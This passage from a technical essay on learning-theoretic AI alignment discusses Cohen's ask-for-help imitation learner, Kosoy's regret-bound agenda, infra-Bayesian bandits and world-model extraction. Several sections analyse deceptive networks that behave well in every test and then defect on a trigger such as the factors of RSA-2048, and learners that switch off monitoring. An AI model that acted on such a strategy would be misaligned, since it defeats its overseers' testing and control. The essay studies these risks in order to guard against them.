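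Kosoy sketched a different rule in the same discussion, which makes the role of the gap clearer. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, and all the malign ones together have at most $\varepsilon$. With two possible actions and hypotheses that make definite predictions, the learner adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses behind each action. It acts if one side leads by more than $\varepsilon$ or the other side has no support, and otherwise asks. While a lot of weight survives, it asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis of weight $\delta$ or more. The number of questions is therefore roughly

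$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

In the example, this is $95+32$, or 127. With a gap of 100 bits, it is more than $10^{30}$. Christiano agreed that the rule settles how many questions a Bayesian learner needs to ask if the human's behaviour is deterministic, but he thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is $2^{100}$ or more. He also questioned whether it is always safe to stop and wait for an answer, since many systems might stop at once.

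Nobody in the discussion could show how large the gap is, or even which hypothesis is simpler. Hubinger argued that a deceptive agent can do well in training with almost any goal, including a very short one, while an honest agent has to encode everything its designers want. Cohen expected the opposite, because a treacherous model has to work out both what the human would do and when to betray them, and he thought the first part alone should be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part can be more complex than the whole, because a short program can write out a longer program and run it. He is right, but this shows only that Cohen's argument isn't a proof.

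*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* noted in 2021 that most work on such problems had been informal or semi-formal. Cohen still thinks the danger is small. In an undated paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the learner.

### The argument about SGD

Hubinger thought the theorem was progress but doubted that it would apply to practical training. A Bayesian learner is safe because it keeps track of a huge number of hypotheses, which takes a lot of computation. He expected that engineers would always prefer a local search such as SGD, which stops once it finds one model that works. If SGD in effect returns the MAP hypothesis under some simplicity prior, it is hard to see how to get the other hypotheses in the top set from it.

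Kosoy rejected the sharp contrast between Bayesian learning and SGD. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian learning, in the sense that it needs only a reasonable amount of data relative to some rich prior. Someone would still have to prove this for a given algorithm, and then modify the algorithm to ask when it isn't confident. Hubinger agreed that SGD must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but didn't think the error bounds would follow.

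Cohen partly agreed with Hubinger. His method relies on error bounds, which neural networks don't have, and he thought that algorithms with proper bounds might be safer components for advanced AI. He also argued that a system limited to the first model it found could hardly do science, so a capable network would have to consider many hypotheses internally. That may be true, but a network that considers the faithful hypothesis won't necessarily stop and ask because of it.

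Kosoy then proposed training a network to know when to ask. It would practise in synthetic environments drawn from a simplicity prior, with no access to the real world. Asking would earn zero, and a prediction would earn

$$1-(1-d)\max_i\frac{p_i+c}{q_i+c},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of outcome $i$, $q_i$ is the true one, and $c$ and $d$ are small constants. With $c=0.01$ and $d=0.1$, a perfect prediction earns 0.1, while giving a 50 per cent chance to something impossible earns about −45. A network that maximised this reward would predict only when it was confident. Kosoy said that the formula was probably not quite right.

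Hubinger objected that nothing guarantees that the trained network will pursue this reward. A deceptive network could behave well in every test and wait for a sign that the tests were over. His example was the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, so testers couldn't produce them. Kosoy answered that, by the realizability assumption, the real world is another draw from the same prior as the practice environments, so the network couldn't tell them apart. Hubinger thought that any competitive system would see text from the internet and so could tell. Kosoy concluded that Hubinger was really objecting to realizability, which Cohen's theorem also assumes, and not to the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference.

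Hubinger and Kosoy turned out to mean different things by realizability. Hubinger meant only that the true hypothesis has some prior weight, which doesn't help if training returns a deceptive hypothesis with more prior weight. Kosoy meant that one can treat the true environment as a sample from the prior, with bounds that get worse as its prior weight falls. Hubinger accepted that the difficulty lies in realizability under Kosoy's definition, but he seriously questioned whether the assumption would hold in practice.

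This concession applies to Kosoy's synthetic training and does not affect his first objection. In the two-hypothesis example, realizability holds because the faithful hypothesis is in the class, yet the MAP learner still switches off the monitoring. Kosoy's assumption is also strong. If a network passes 1,000 tests drawn from the prior, its failure rate on further draws is unlikely to be much above 0.1 per cent. But if the real world has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, a network that fails only there would almost certainly pass every test anyone could run.

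### Several training runs

Kosoy also suggested training several networks from different random starting weights, or adding noise to the training, and using the results as the top set. This could work if each run is a random draw from the posterior. Each run then has a 1 in 33 chance of being faithful, and 98 runs have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faithful network. If every run instead returns the MAP hypothesis, all of them are deceptive and a thousand runs are no better than one. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, trained networks mostly followed Bayesian probabilities, which favours random draws over MAP for small classifiers. With a gap of 100 bits, even random draws would not help.

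Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process are likely to be highly correlated, and more so as they get larger. Runs with independent seeds are statistically independent once the data, architecture and procedure are fixed, so he must mean that the distribution they come from is narrow. If only one run in a million gives a faithful network, it takes about three million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

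Later evidence on average behaviour mostly agrees with him. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that when image classifiers are grouped and each group is averaged, the averages disagree less as the groups grow. Averaging should have this effect, but small networks trained on handwritten digits show a similar one as they get wider, as if a wide network were already an average of many narrower ones. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that networks for data about connected points reach very similar predictions from independent starts. They still agree when the inputs shift and their errors grow, which is when a learner should ask for help. These networks smooth values across neighbouring points, so the result may not hold for other types of network.

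*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares language models trained with three seeds on 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. The median difference between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one percentage point of accuracy where models do clearly better than chance. But in a tenth of the combinations, the difference was above 0.16, or about eight points. Two models with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates that the failures of such models overlap only partly.

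Using different designs may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while random choices would have matched 33 per cent of the time. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be due to the questions, since a tempting wrong answer will mislead anyone who knows a little about the subject.

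None of these studies measures how often training produces a network that differs on the rare inputs that matter, which is what the dispute is about. Average disagreement can't reveal this, because a deceptive network and a faithful one give the same answers on ordinary inputs. If 98 networks agree closely on those inputs, all 98 could be deceptive, or 97 could be deceptive and one faithful.

The scheme is also practical only if the networks are somewhat correlated. Suppose 98 networks each deviate from the human on 1 per cent of ordinary inputs, independently of one another. At least one will then deviate on 63 per cent of inputs, so the system will ask about most of them. Ideally, the networks would agree on all routine inputs but have independent chances of being deceptive, but there is no known way to arrange this. Running 98 networks also takes 98 times as much compute as running one,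 and Christiano listed this extra compute among the main open problems.

### What a proof would need besides the prior

If theorists knew the prior precisely enough to compare faithful and deceptive hypotheses, they could bound the gap between them. This would be a gain from the first strategy, because the number of questions and the number of training runs both depend on the gap. But a proof about trained networks would also need a lower bound on the chance that training ends at a faithful hypothesis. For instance, if a theorem showed that the chance of training reaching any given function is at least a tenth of that function's posterior probability, the faithful hypothesis would turn up in at least 0.3 per cent of runs, and about 1,000 runs would be enough. For the labellings that Mingard and colleagues could compare, the two probabilities were often within a factor of ten, but those were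 the common labellings, and a safety proof may depend on a rare one.

The proof would also have to cover what happens after the human answers. In Cohen's theorem, an answer changes the weights of a fixed set of hypotheses, and any hypothesis that gave the answer zero probability is permanently ruled out. Retraining a network on the answer provides no comparable assurance. The network may learn the right response to that one situation and remain deceptive in others, or its behaviour may change in situations nobody has checked.

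Kosoy's conjecture would not provide these facts even if it were true. Her condition on learning requires a good regret bound only where there are no traps. Suppose a MAP learner follows the deceptive hypothesis once, finds out it was wrong, and is faithful from then on. If someone can switch the monitoring back on, that one mistake adds almost nothing to the learner's average regret over a million rounds. Gradient descent could therefore learn the frugal universal prior in her sense and still produce an agent that makes this mistake where nobody can undo it.

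## Building new algorithms with proven regret bounds

Researchers could avoid these difficulties by building agents without gradient descent. They would write down an agent's hypotheses and its rule for choosing actions, then prove a regret bound before running it. Nobody would have to work out which function training had found among the many that fit the data. If such agents replaced trained networks, premise 1 of the objection would be false, because the systems that could do great harm would no longer come from gradient descent.

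### Kosoy's plan

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a route to a working AI that assumes a still-informal protocol called physicalist superimitation, in which the AI works out what a particular person wants and pursues it more effectively than that person could. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI finds all the agents in it and picks out the user, discarding the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one. It infers the user's utility function, a measure of how much they value each possible outcome. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility for the user, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.

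A protocol like this is necessary because a regret bound guarantees only that an agent does well by its own reward. The protocol is supposed to make that reward match what the user cares about. Kosoy points out that the AI can infer goals exactly only from an ideal agent, which it could not improve on. With a real person, errors in the inference might cancel out the gains from better planning. She tentatively proposes addressing this by giving the AI more computing power than the person has.

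Theorists would begin with the foundations, such as limited computation and guarantees for individual environments, and then make the protocol rigorous in a toy model with unrealistic assumptions. The first toy models might require only that the agent be computable, with no limit on time or memory. Later ones would limit its memory and then its running time, until the agent had to run in time polynomial in the length of a hypothesis's description. This rules out any agent that has to compute over every state of the world, since a short description can cover an astronomical number of states.

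The next step after the toy models would be a semi-realistic model, which people could implement at least in some utopian scenario. Kosoy's example is a world where all research on AI capabilities has stopped and people have 100 years to get the AI running. Meanwhile, researchers in other fields would answer the questions outside computer science that the proof depends on. Engineers would then build the system.

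At one extreme, the final step would be to implement the algorithm from the theorem and formally verify the code. At the other, engineers would build something loosely based on the model and argue that the differences don't matter. Kosoy says that the algorithm might or might not resemble deep learning, depending mainly on how theorists solve the problem of limited computation. The looser version gives up part of the strategy's advantage, since the case for safety would again include an informal argument about a complicated system. It would still be an improvement if that argument covered a few known differences rather than the whole system.

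### Languages for a tractable prior

The plan depends on finding the frugal universal prior, which must be both rich and feasible to use. Designers also need a language for writing its hypotheses, and Kosoy named three candidates in 2023.

Compositional polytope-MDPs build large Markov decision processes out of small ones with two operations. One combines processes that don't affect one another. The other arranges processes in a hierarchy of time scales, so that a fast process, such as steering a car, can sit inside a slow one, such as planning a journey. An agent can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, as the condition on planning requires. The hierarchy may also help explain instrumental values, things an agent wants because they help it get something else. But these two operations don't describe much of the world, where parts often affect one another.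 In 2023 Kosoy still listed proving regret bounds for this language and adding operations to it as future work.

String machines are more expressive. They are based on string diagrams, which come from a branch of mathematics called category theory and show processes as boxes joined by wires. Theorists can use the diagrams to construct machines that read and write sequences. These machines can behave randomly, so they can describe Markov decision processes. One version can describe any computer program, including the programs that run forever, which make AIXI's prior unusable. Kosoy says there are natural ways to restrict the language, but theorists still have to find out how much each restricted version can express and which algorithms can learn and plan with it.

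Infra-Bayesian logic replaces the sets of ordinary logic with a generalised form of credal set. In ordinary logic, the predicate "red" picks out a set of objects. In infra-Bayesian logic, a predicate can also give a range for the probability of an event, so a formula can partially describe how the world changes. The version best suited to this has technical gaps in its definition, and the fully defined version seems less natural for describing environments. There are hints that the simplest fragment is easier to compute with than ordinary propositional logic, but there is no firm result.

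In a later review of her overview, Kosoy mentioned an article on the running time of string machines and an unpublished draft on compositional polytope-MDPs by researchers she had mentored. She also reported preliminary results of her own but called the problem of finding a suitable language "still very much open".

### Bandits with an adversary

Theorists have made more progress on regret bounds for simpler agents. In Kosoy's thesis on imprecise bandits, an adversary can choose any distribution from an action's credal set in each round, based on everything that has happened so far. The adversary represents whatever the agent can't model.

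One of her examples has three outcomes, 0, 1 and 2, of which only 2 earns a point. Each possible distribution is a point in a triangle, whose corners represent certainty of each outcome and whose centre represents equal probabilities. The agent turns a dial to select a straight line through the centre, and the adversary picks any point on that line. If the line passes through the corner for outcome 2, the adversary can pick the point where it meets the opposite side, where outcome 2 never happens. If the line is parallel to that side, outcome 2 has a probability of one third whichever point the adversary picks, and no setting guarantees more. The agent doesn't know which dial setting gives which line, so it has to find the right one by trial and error.

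Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB, starts with every hypothesis in its class. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward and repeats the best action under that hypothesis. Once the average outcome narrows the possibilities substantially, the algorithm removes the hypotheses that fit this average badly and selects again. A false hypothesis does little harm while the average outcome stays close to what the hypothesis allows, because the agent then earns about as much as the hypothesis guarantees. If the average moves further away, the algorithm removes the hypothesis.

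Kosoy proves that the regret over $N$ rounds is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\,D_Z^{2}\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{N}+D_Z^2\,C\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constant and logarithmic factors. $D_Z$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis, $D_W$ is the number of equations a hypothesis imposes on the outcome, and $C$ is the range of the rewards. $R$ and $S$ depend on the geometry of the credal sets. The number of actions doesn't appear, so the bound still holds when there are infinitely many, as with the dial. If the best action is always better than the others by a clear margin, the regret grows only logarithmically with $N$.

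The hidden constants are large. For a game in which two players have two moves each and the agent doesn't know the payoffs, Kosoy's theorem for finite sets of outcomes, with the settings she suggests, gives a bound that drops below the worst possible regret only after about 20 trillion rounds. Nobody could use this bound to certify a real system, though the algorithm may do far better than the bound, and older methods for adversarial bandits already work for small games like this one.

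There is also a restriction on the hypotheses. Each must consist of equations, such as "the probability of rain is 0.3", and can't include an inequality, such as "the probability of rain is at least 0.3". The urn whose probability of red lies between 0.3 and 0.45 is therefore outside the theorem. Kosoy shows that this isn't just a weakness of her proof. For one family of inequalities in $D$ dimensions, every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

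$$N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}.$$

With $D=4$ this is $N^{1/3}$, but with $D=21$ it is $N^{0.9}$, so average regret per round shrinks extremely slowly. Partial knowledge of the world often takes the form of inequalities, so a real-world agent would need hypotheses with additional structure.

### Learning by betting

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a more general theory that allows any closed convex credal sets. In one of its examples, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but people's behaviour may depend on what the robot did before, in ways it can't predict. A hypothesis can be right about the objects while placing almost no constraints on people's behaviour, which makes realizability a much weaker assumption.

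Their algorithm has to predict outcomes before it can choose actions, and for this it runs an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some starting wealth. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds are far from anything a true hypothesis permits, its bettor makes a profit on average. No bettor can end up with more than all the money, so this can't go on for long. With $|H|$ hypotheses and confidence $1-\delta$, the total inaccuracy of the odds, measured by a squared distance between distributions, is at most

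$$\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

For 1,000 hypotheses and 99 per cent confidence, this is about 12.2, however many rounds there are.

Accurate odds in this sense can still be too optimistic. Suppose an action earns 0.8 on average, a true hypothesis implies only that it earns at least 0.7, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction never contradicts the hypothesis, so the bettor who backs the hypothesis makes no money. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimist, a bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. A Bayesian with complete hypotheses doesn't need one, because predicting the outcomes accurately also predicts the reward accurately.

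Given the market's current estimate $\bar M$, the algorithm chooses actions at random with probabilities $p$ that balance reward against information. A closely related quantity makes the balance explicit:

$$\min_p\max_{M\in H}\left(\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[f^{\bar M}(a)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\right).$$

Here $f^M(a)$ is the reward that $M$ guarantees for action $a$, $D$ is the distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution that $M$ permits, and $\gamma$ sets the value of information. The expression is small if, for every hypothesis, the agent either earns nearly what the hypothesis guarantees or is likely to find evidence against it. Appel and Kosoy show that the rate at which such a quantity shrinks largely determines whether the agent's regret can grow more slowly than time raised to some fixed power below 1.

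The benchmark is again a guaranteed reward, but several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent has to match the best guarantee among the true ones. This reduces the earlier worry that an agent could refuse the 35-dollar ticket every day and have no regret. If the agent's class also contains the true hypothesis that the probability of red is between 0.44 and 0.46, the agent has to learn to buy the ticket to have low regret.

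Applied to Kosoy's earlier bandits, the theory replaces the factor $D_Z^2$ with $D_Z$, which for 20 dimensions makes the bound about 20 times smaller. Appel and Kosoy also treat Markov decision processes in which an adversary picks each transition from a credal set. The agent plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, in a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and its regret is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{H^2S^3A\,T}\right).$$

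The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$, so the new bound is smaller when $T$ is large enough, but the new bound increases faster with the number of states. If we put both on the same reward scale and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. With ten states and two actions, that is 20 million episodes.

Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that the algorithm for these processes isn't computationally efficient. They don't know whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret that grows only as $\sqrt T$. Such an algorithm exists for the related problem of learning a two-player game, but it requires observing the opponent's moves. Here the opponent represents everything in the world that the agent can't model, so the agent usually has no moves to observe.

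### Predicting with sets of answers

Some of the difficulty remains even if the agent only predicts. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a learner that answers each question with a set of possible labels. For example, a car at rest may stay where it is or pull away, depending on the driver, but physics limits how far it can get in a second. A good prediction includes what actually happens and leaves out everything that the true hypothesis rules out. If $y$ is what happens, $\alpha$ is the predicted set and $h^*(x)$ is the set that the true hypothesis allows in situation $x$, the prediction counts as correct when

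$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

A learner can therefore be overconfident, by leaving out what happens, or underconfident, by including something impossible.

In ordinary online prediction with definite answers, the best learner for a class either makes a bounded number of mistakes or can be wrong in every round. Kosoy proves that when sets of answers replace definite ones, there is exactly one more possibility, in which the number of mistakes over $N$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt N$.

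In everyday terms, her example of this is a row of numbered lamps. One unknown lamp always shows green, and the others may show red or green. After a lamp has shown green ten times in a row, the learner can't be sure whether red is impossible or merely hasn't come up. Suppose there are $N = 10{,}000$ checks. The learner predicts "red or green" for each lamp until it has shown green 100 times without a red, and then predicts "green". It makes at most 100 underconfident predictions about the always-green lamp. It can make an overconfident mistake about a lamp only after checking it 100 times, and only once, because it then knows that the lamp can show red. It therefore makes at most 100 of those mistakes in 10,000 checks. The total is at most 200, or $2\sqrt N$, and by Kosoy's lower bound no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

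The theorem limits mistakes but not computation. Kosoy's optimal algorithm makes the fewest possible mistakes by comparing every possible set of labels in each round, and 100 labels can form about $10^{30}$ sets. Her other algorithm avoids this but keeps a weight for each hypothesis, which is impractical for a rich class. Both algorithms assume realizability, and Kosoy reports that early attempts to remove that assumption suggest the classical methods don't work here.

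### Traps and the cost of planning

None of these theorems deals with traps, which are mistakes the agent can't undo. A bandit's actions have no lasting effect on what the adversary may do, and an episode ends after a fixed number of steps. When traps are possible, planning can be infeasible even if the agent has a short list of simple hypotheses and knows the exact probability of each.

Suppose an agent walks once along a corridor with 100 levers, putting each one up or down, and can't turn back. A door opens as soon as a certain condition is met, and behind it the agent earns a point in every later round. If the door is still shut at the end of the corridor, the agent never earns anything. There are 500 equally likely hypotheses about the condition, each of the form "lever 3 is up, or lever 41 is down, or lever 77 is up".

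Until the door opens, the agent sees the same thing under every hypothesis. Its plan is therefore a list of 100 lever positions, and over a long future its expected reward is nearly proportional to the number of conditions the list satisfies. Finding the list that satisfies the most conditions is NP-hard. Choosing the positions at random satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any noticeably larger share is NP-hard, even when some list satisfies them all.

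The problem would be easy if the agent could go back to the start, because it could satisfy one condition on each trip and would get through the door within 500 trips. The trap forces it to choose just one of $2^{100}$ lists and cover as many hypotheses as it can with that choice.

Kosoy notes that NP-hardness doesn't rule out approximation algorithms, and suggests looking for the best approximation a feasible algorithm can achieve. A seven-eighths approximation would be good enough for many purposes, but a one-in-eight chance of permanent failure is a weak safety guarantee. Real problems may be easier than the hardest corridors, as often happens with NP-hard problems, but anyone writing a proof would have to specify what makes them easier.

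Kosoy also suggests starting from a set of actions that people already know to be safe. By exploring those, the agent may discover that others are safe too, and theorists could compare its performance with the best policy it could reach this way. With a rich prior, however, the agent can only approximately confirm that a new action is safe. She also proposes agents that run programs internally and learn from the results. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so such an agent could learn about computation by trial and error and use what it learned to plan in the outside world. This could help it exploit patterns in the problems it meets, but if the general problem is intractable, some cases will remain hard however much the agent practices.

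### Passwords

Ruling out traps doesn't rule out the locked terminal, whose 20-bit password takes about 524,000 attempts to guess on average even though the terminal has a short description. Letting the regret bound also grow moderately with the environment's diameter (the time it takes to get from any state to any other) doesn't solve the problem, because the diameter is small too. Someone who knows the password needs only 20 keystrokes to enter it.

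Theorists could exclude such environments by assuming that random actions have a good chance of reaching every state. This would rule out the terminal, which twenty random keystrokes open only about once in a million tries. Kosoy considers the assumption too restrictive. It would also rule out ordinary tasks such as writing a letter or repairing an engine, which random actions rarely accomplish.

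She prefers to change what counts as regret. One can split the description of the terminal into a structured part, "there is a 20-bit password", and a random part, the 20 bits themselves. Her proposed guarantee would require the agent to learn the structure but treat the random part like a die roll. The benchmark would then be someone who understands terminals but also has to guess this password. This seems a fair standard for judging a learner, but if some fact about the user's values could be found only by guessing, an agent could meet the standard without ever learning it.

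### Would anyone use such a system?

The three papers contain theorems rather than experiments, so they give no scores to compare with a trained network's. The nearest comparison is on small two-player games, a special case of the bandits Kosoy studies. Her thesis cites earlier work by other researchers, who tested their own algorithms on such games against Exp3, a standard method for adversarial bandits. Kosoy notes that Exp3 did worse in practice, even though the new algorithms' proven bounds were no better. A bound can therefore be a poor guide to which algorithm performs best. Cohen and colleagues did run their imitation learner, but the test used a made-up travel agency.

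Some algorithms with guarantees, such as UCB, work well for small problems like choosing which of several adverts to show. But no algorithm with a comparable guarantee can read a page of text or write a program, and existing neural networks can do both. A company choosing between a capable network and a provably safe agent that can barely play matching pennies would choose the network.

A weak agent would be inadequate for Kosoy's purposes even if people were willing to use it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a solution in which aligned AI protects humanity from unaligned AI, so the aligned AI must be at least roughly as capable. Kosoy believes her protocol wouldn't handicap an AI much, because the AI would pursue goals in the world directly, with no limits on what it may know or do. She acknowledges that the AI might face further disadvantages from its unusual objective and from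 adjusting the prior to avoid traps and harmful side effects of computation. These disadvantages may turn out to be small, or theorists may prove that large ones are unavoidable.

Supporters can reply that neural networks can be combined with ideas from algorithms that have proven regret bounds. In DeepMind's AlphaZero, a network suggests and evaluates moves, and a search rule related to UCB gives a bonus to moves the search has seldom tried. UCB's guarantee doesn't apply to AlphaZero, because the network's evaluations have no proven limit on their errors, but the idea behind the rule is still useful.

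The betting market suggests a way to use trained networks and still have a guarantee. Suppose engineers train 1,000 networks to predict the results of a few actions. They turn each network into the hypothesis that the true probabilities are always within 0.05 of its predictions. The market works wherever its hypotheses come from, so if at least one of the 1,000 is true, the agent will learn to earn about as much as the best true hypothesis guarantees. If the network behind that hypothesis gives an action a 90 per cent chance of success, the hypothesis guarantees a chance of at least 85 per cent.

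Engineers would still have to show that at least one of the networks is never off by more than 0.05, even in situations they haven't tested. That is a claim about what training produces, so this version of the strategy doesn't make premise 1 false. They would need to know less, though, because one reliable network would be enough, they wouldn't have to identify it, and the rest of the argument would be a proof. A wider margin would make the claim easier to defend, but the agent might then find nothing worth doing. With a margin of 0.5, an action that a network rates at 90 per cent would count as only 40 per cent.

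### Time and a slowdown

In 2023, Kosoy was optimistic about finding a solution but found it much harder to say whether one would arrive in time. She thought progress had been good relative to the hours people had put in, and she had seen no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole project. She ended the overview with "See you all in 2028", with the footnote "I hope".

The overview lists 18 numbered research directions. One is to extend the bandit results to full reinforcement learning, ideally covering the earlier work on adversarial Markov decision processes, and another is to analyse how much computation the bandit algorithm needs. Two years later, Appel and Kosoy had done much of the first for environments that restart after each episode, but without an efficient algorithm. This is respectable progress for a very small group, but it is still a long way from the semi-realistic stage, let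 alone an implementation.

A coordinated slowdown in AI development would help with both time and competitiveness. If companies couldn't train stronger networks, theorists would have longer to work, and people might accept an agent that needed ten times as much computing power for the same task in exchange for a guarantee. A slowdown would not help with exponential running time, because an agent that takes $2^{100}$ steps to plan is useless however long people wait. Theorists would still need a frugal prior and a way to deal with traps. A pause of two or three years would also allow for only a few more papers at the recent rate, while Kosoy's example of a favourable scenario lasts a century.

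In *AI alignment metastrategy*, Kosoy argued for developing theory first partly because it does less damage if regulation fails. That may be a reason to fund the work whether or not regulation succeeds, but if regulation fails, the theory is also less likely to be ready. The strategy therefore depends on political decisions more than its mathematical character suggests.

AI systems that write mathematical proofs could change the estimate, because the agenda is short of researchers and many of its open problems are precise enough to hand to such a system. These include closing the $\sqrt{\log N}$ gap between the upper and lower bounds for ambiguous learning, and finding an efficient algorithm for adversarial decision processes. Counterexamples would also be useful. For example, Kosoy conjectured in the overview that an ideal agent's behaviour largely determines its utility function, but later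 added that this was false as stated.

Reviewers of the overview disagreed about what this implies. One thought the main use of automated alignment researchers might be to solve the problems Kosoy set out. Another liked the agenda but thought safety theory built on AIXI was overrated compared with approaches that rely on automating research.

Proof-writing systems will probably help researchers prove the theorems sooner. They help less with questions in the agenda where nobody yet knows what to prove, such as what would count as a good guarantee in a world with traps, or which language suits the real world. AI that speeds up this research can also speed up the development of more powerful networks, which leaves less time to finish. A computer can check a formal proof, so people don't have to trust its author, but they would still have to judge whether a definition of safety proposed by an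 AI was the right one.

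## Low regret as a standard for agents trained by any method

Regret depends only on how an agent behaves, not on whether the agent is a neural network, a hand-written program or a person. Suppose theorists prove that every policy with low regret on some class of environments has a property P. If a trained network has low regret on that class, we can conclude that it has P without knowing how gradient descent found its weights. This is the case for rejecting premise 2, the claim that a theory bears on a system's safety only if it implies something about what the system's training produces.

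Learning theorists already prefer theorems of this form, for a reason unrelated to neural networks. As Matolcsi explains in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, finding the Bayes-optimal policy is usually intractable, so a result about that policy alone may not apply to any agent that anyone can build. Low regret is a more realistic expectation for an actual algorithm.

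In the example of the two slot machines, each pull of the worse machine adds 0.4 points of regret on average, so any policy with a regret of at most 120 points in both environments pulls the worse machine at most 300 times on average. In a game of 10,000 rounds, it must therefore play mostly A in one environment and mostly B in the other, which it can only do by responding to its wins and losses. If a network has regret this low, we know without looking inside it that its choices depend on which machine is better.

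### Ideals, forecasts and grades

Three claims about the theory are easy to confuse. The first is that an ideal agent would be infra-Bayesian. The second is a forecast that capable agents will approximate this ideal, however they are trained. The third is only that we can grade an agent by how far it falls short of the ideal.

We can grade an agent by its regret without predicting that its regret will be low. In chess, computers have worked out the best possible result for every position with seven pieces or fewer. Anyone can use these tables to count how often a player turns a win into a draw, and the count is useful even for a beginner whose play is far from perfect.

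An agent's grade depends on which ideal we choose. The agent that refuses the 35-dollar ticket every day can have large regret by the ordinary measure and none by the infra-Bayesian one. So someone who uses the theory as a standard has to defend the ideal, but doesn't have to predict that trained networks will come close to it.

### From competence to a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that one can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices.

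The environment is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and at least two actions. Its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. Instead of a fixed reward, the agent receives a goal, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can have several steps in a fixed order, and it can offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest alternative.

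The agent is a deterministic rule that takes the history and the goal and picks an action. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so the failure rate $\delta$ plays the role of regret. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that if $n$ is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

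$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.048 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 201, and at most a tenth of that at depth 20,001. An agent with a $\delta$ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its error at depth 20,001 is still at most 0.015. So even an unreliable agent must know its environment well if it meets the condition for very long goals.

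The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can either wait or push a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The robot meets its goal if it pushes now and the door opens at most $k$ times in ten later tries, or if it waits now and the door opens more than $k$ times in those tries. Its first move commits it to one of these bets.

The chance of at most two openings is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. The best possible agent therefore bets on "more than $k$" when $k$ is 2 or less and on "at most $k$" when it is 3 or more. The switch at 3 gives an estimate of 3 in 10. An agent with a $\delta$ of 0.5 can switch only at 2, 3 or 4, because switching anywhere else would mean making a bet with less than half the chance of the alternative. More tries make the estimate more precise. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers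 the whole table of transition probabilities.

Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent. They assume nothing about its architecture, its training, or whether its preferences are consistent. The proof requires competence only on the bets, not on every goal of the stated depth.

However, the range of goals matters, because they also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state without its choices revealing any transition probability. For example, if pushing has the same chance of leading to each state as waiting does, either choice is optimal whatever those chances are.

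The agent may also be ignorant of rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, there is a 90 per cent chance that it won't happen in a hundred. The best agent bets against it even when $k$ is zero, and the estimate is also zero. An agent could therefore do well on goals of this length without knowing about a rare accident that a safety researcher may need it to know about.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then asked them to choose between goals of various depths. With the maximum depth set to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them,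 but the procedure still worked. The agents planned with an explicit model, although the procedure had no access to it. The experiment is therefore evidence that the procedure can recover a model, but only the theorem supports the claim that agents without an explicit model have learned one.

Richens and colleagues hope that people will be able to extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan, and that it applies only when the agent sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the second limitation. Extracting a model also requires a list of states, and nobody has one for the world that a language model's users live in.

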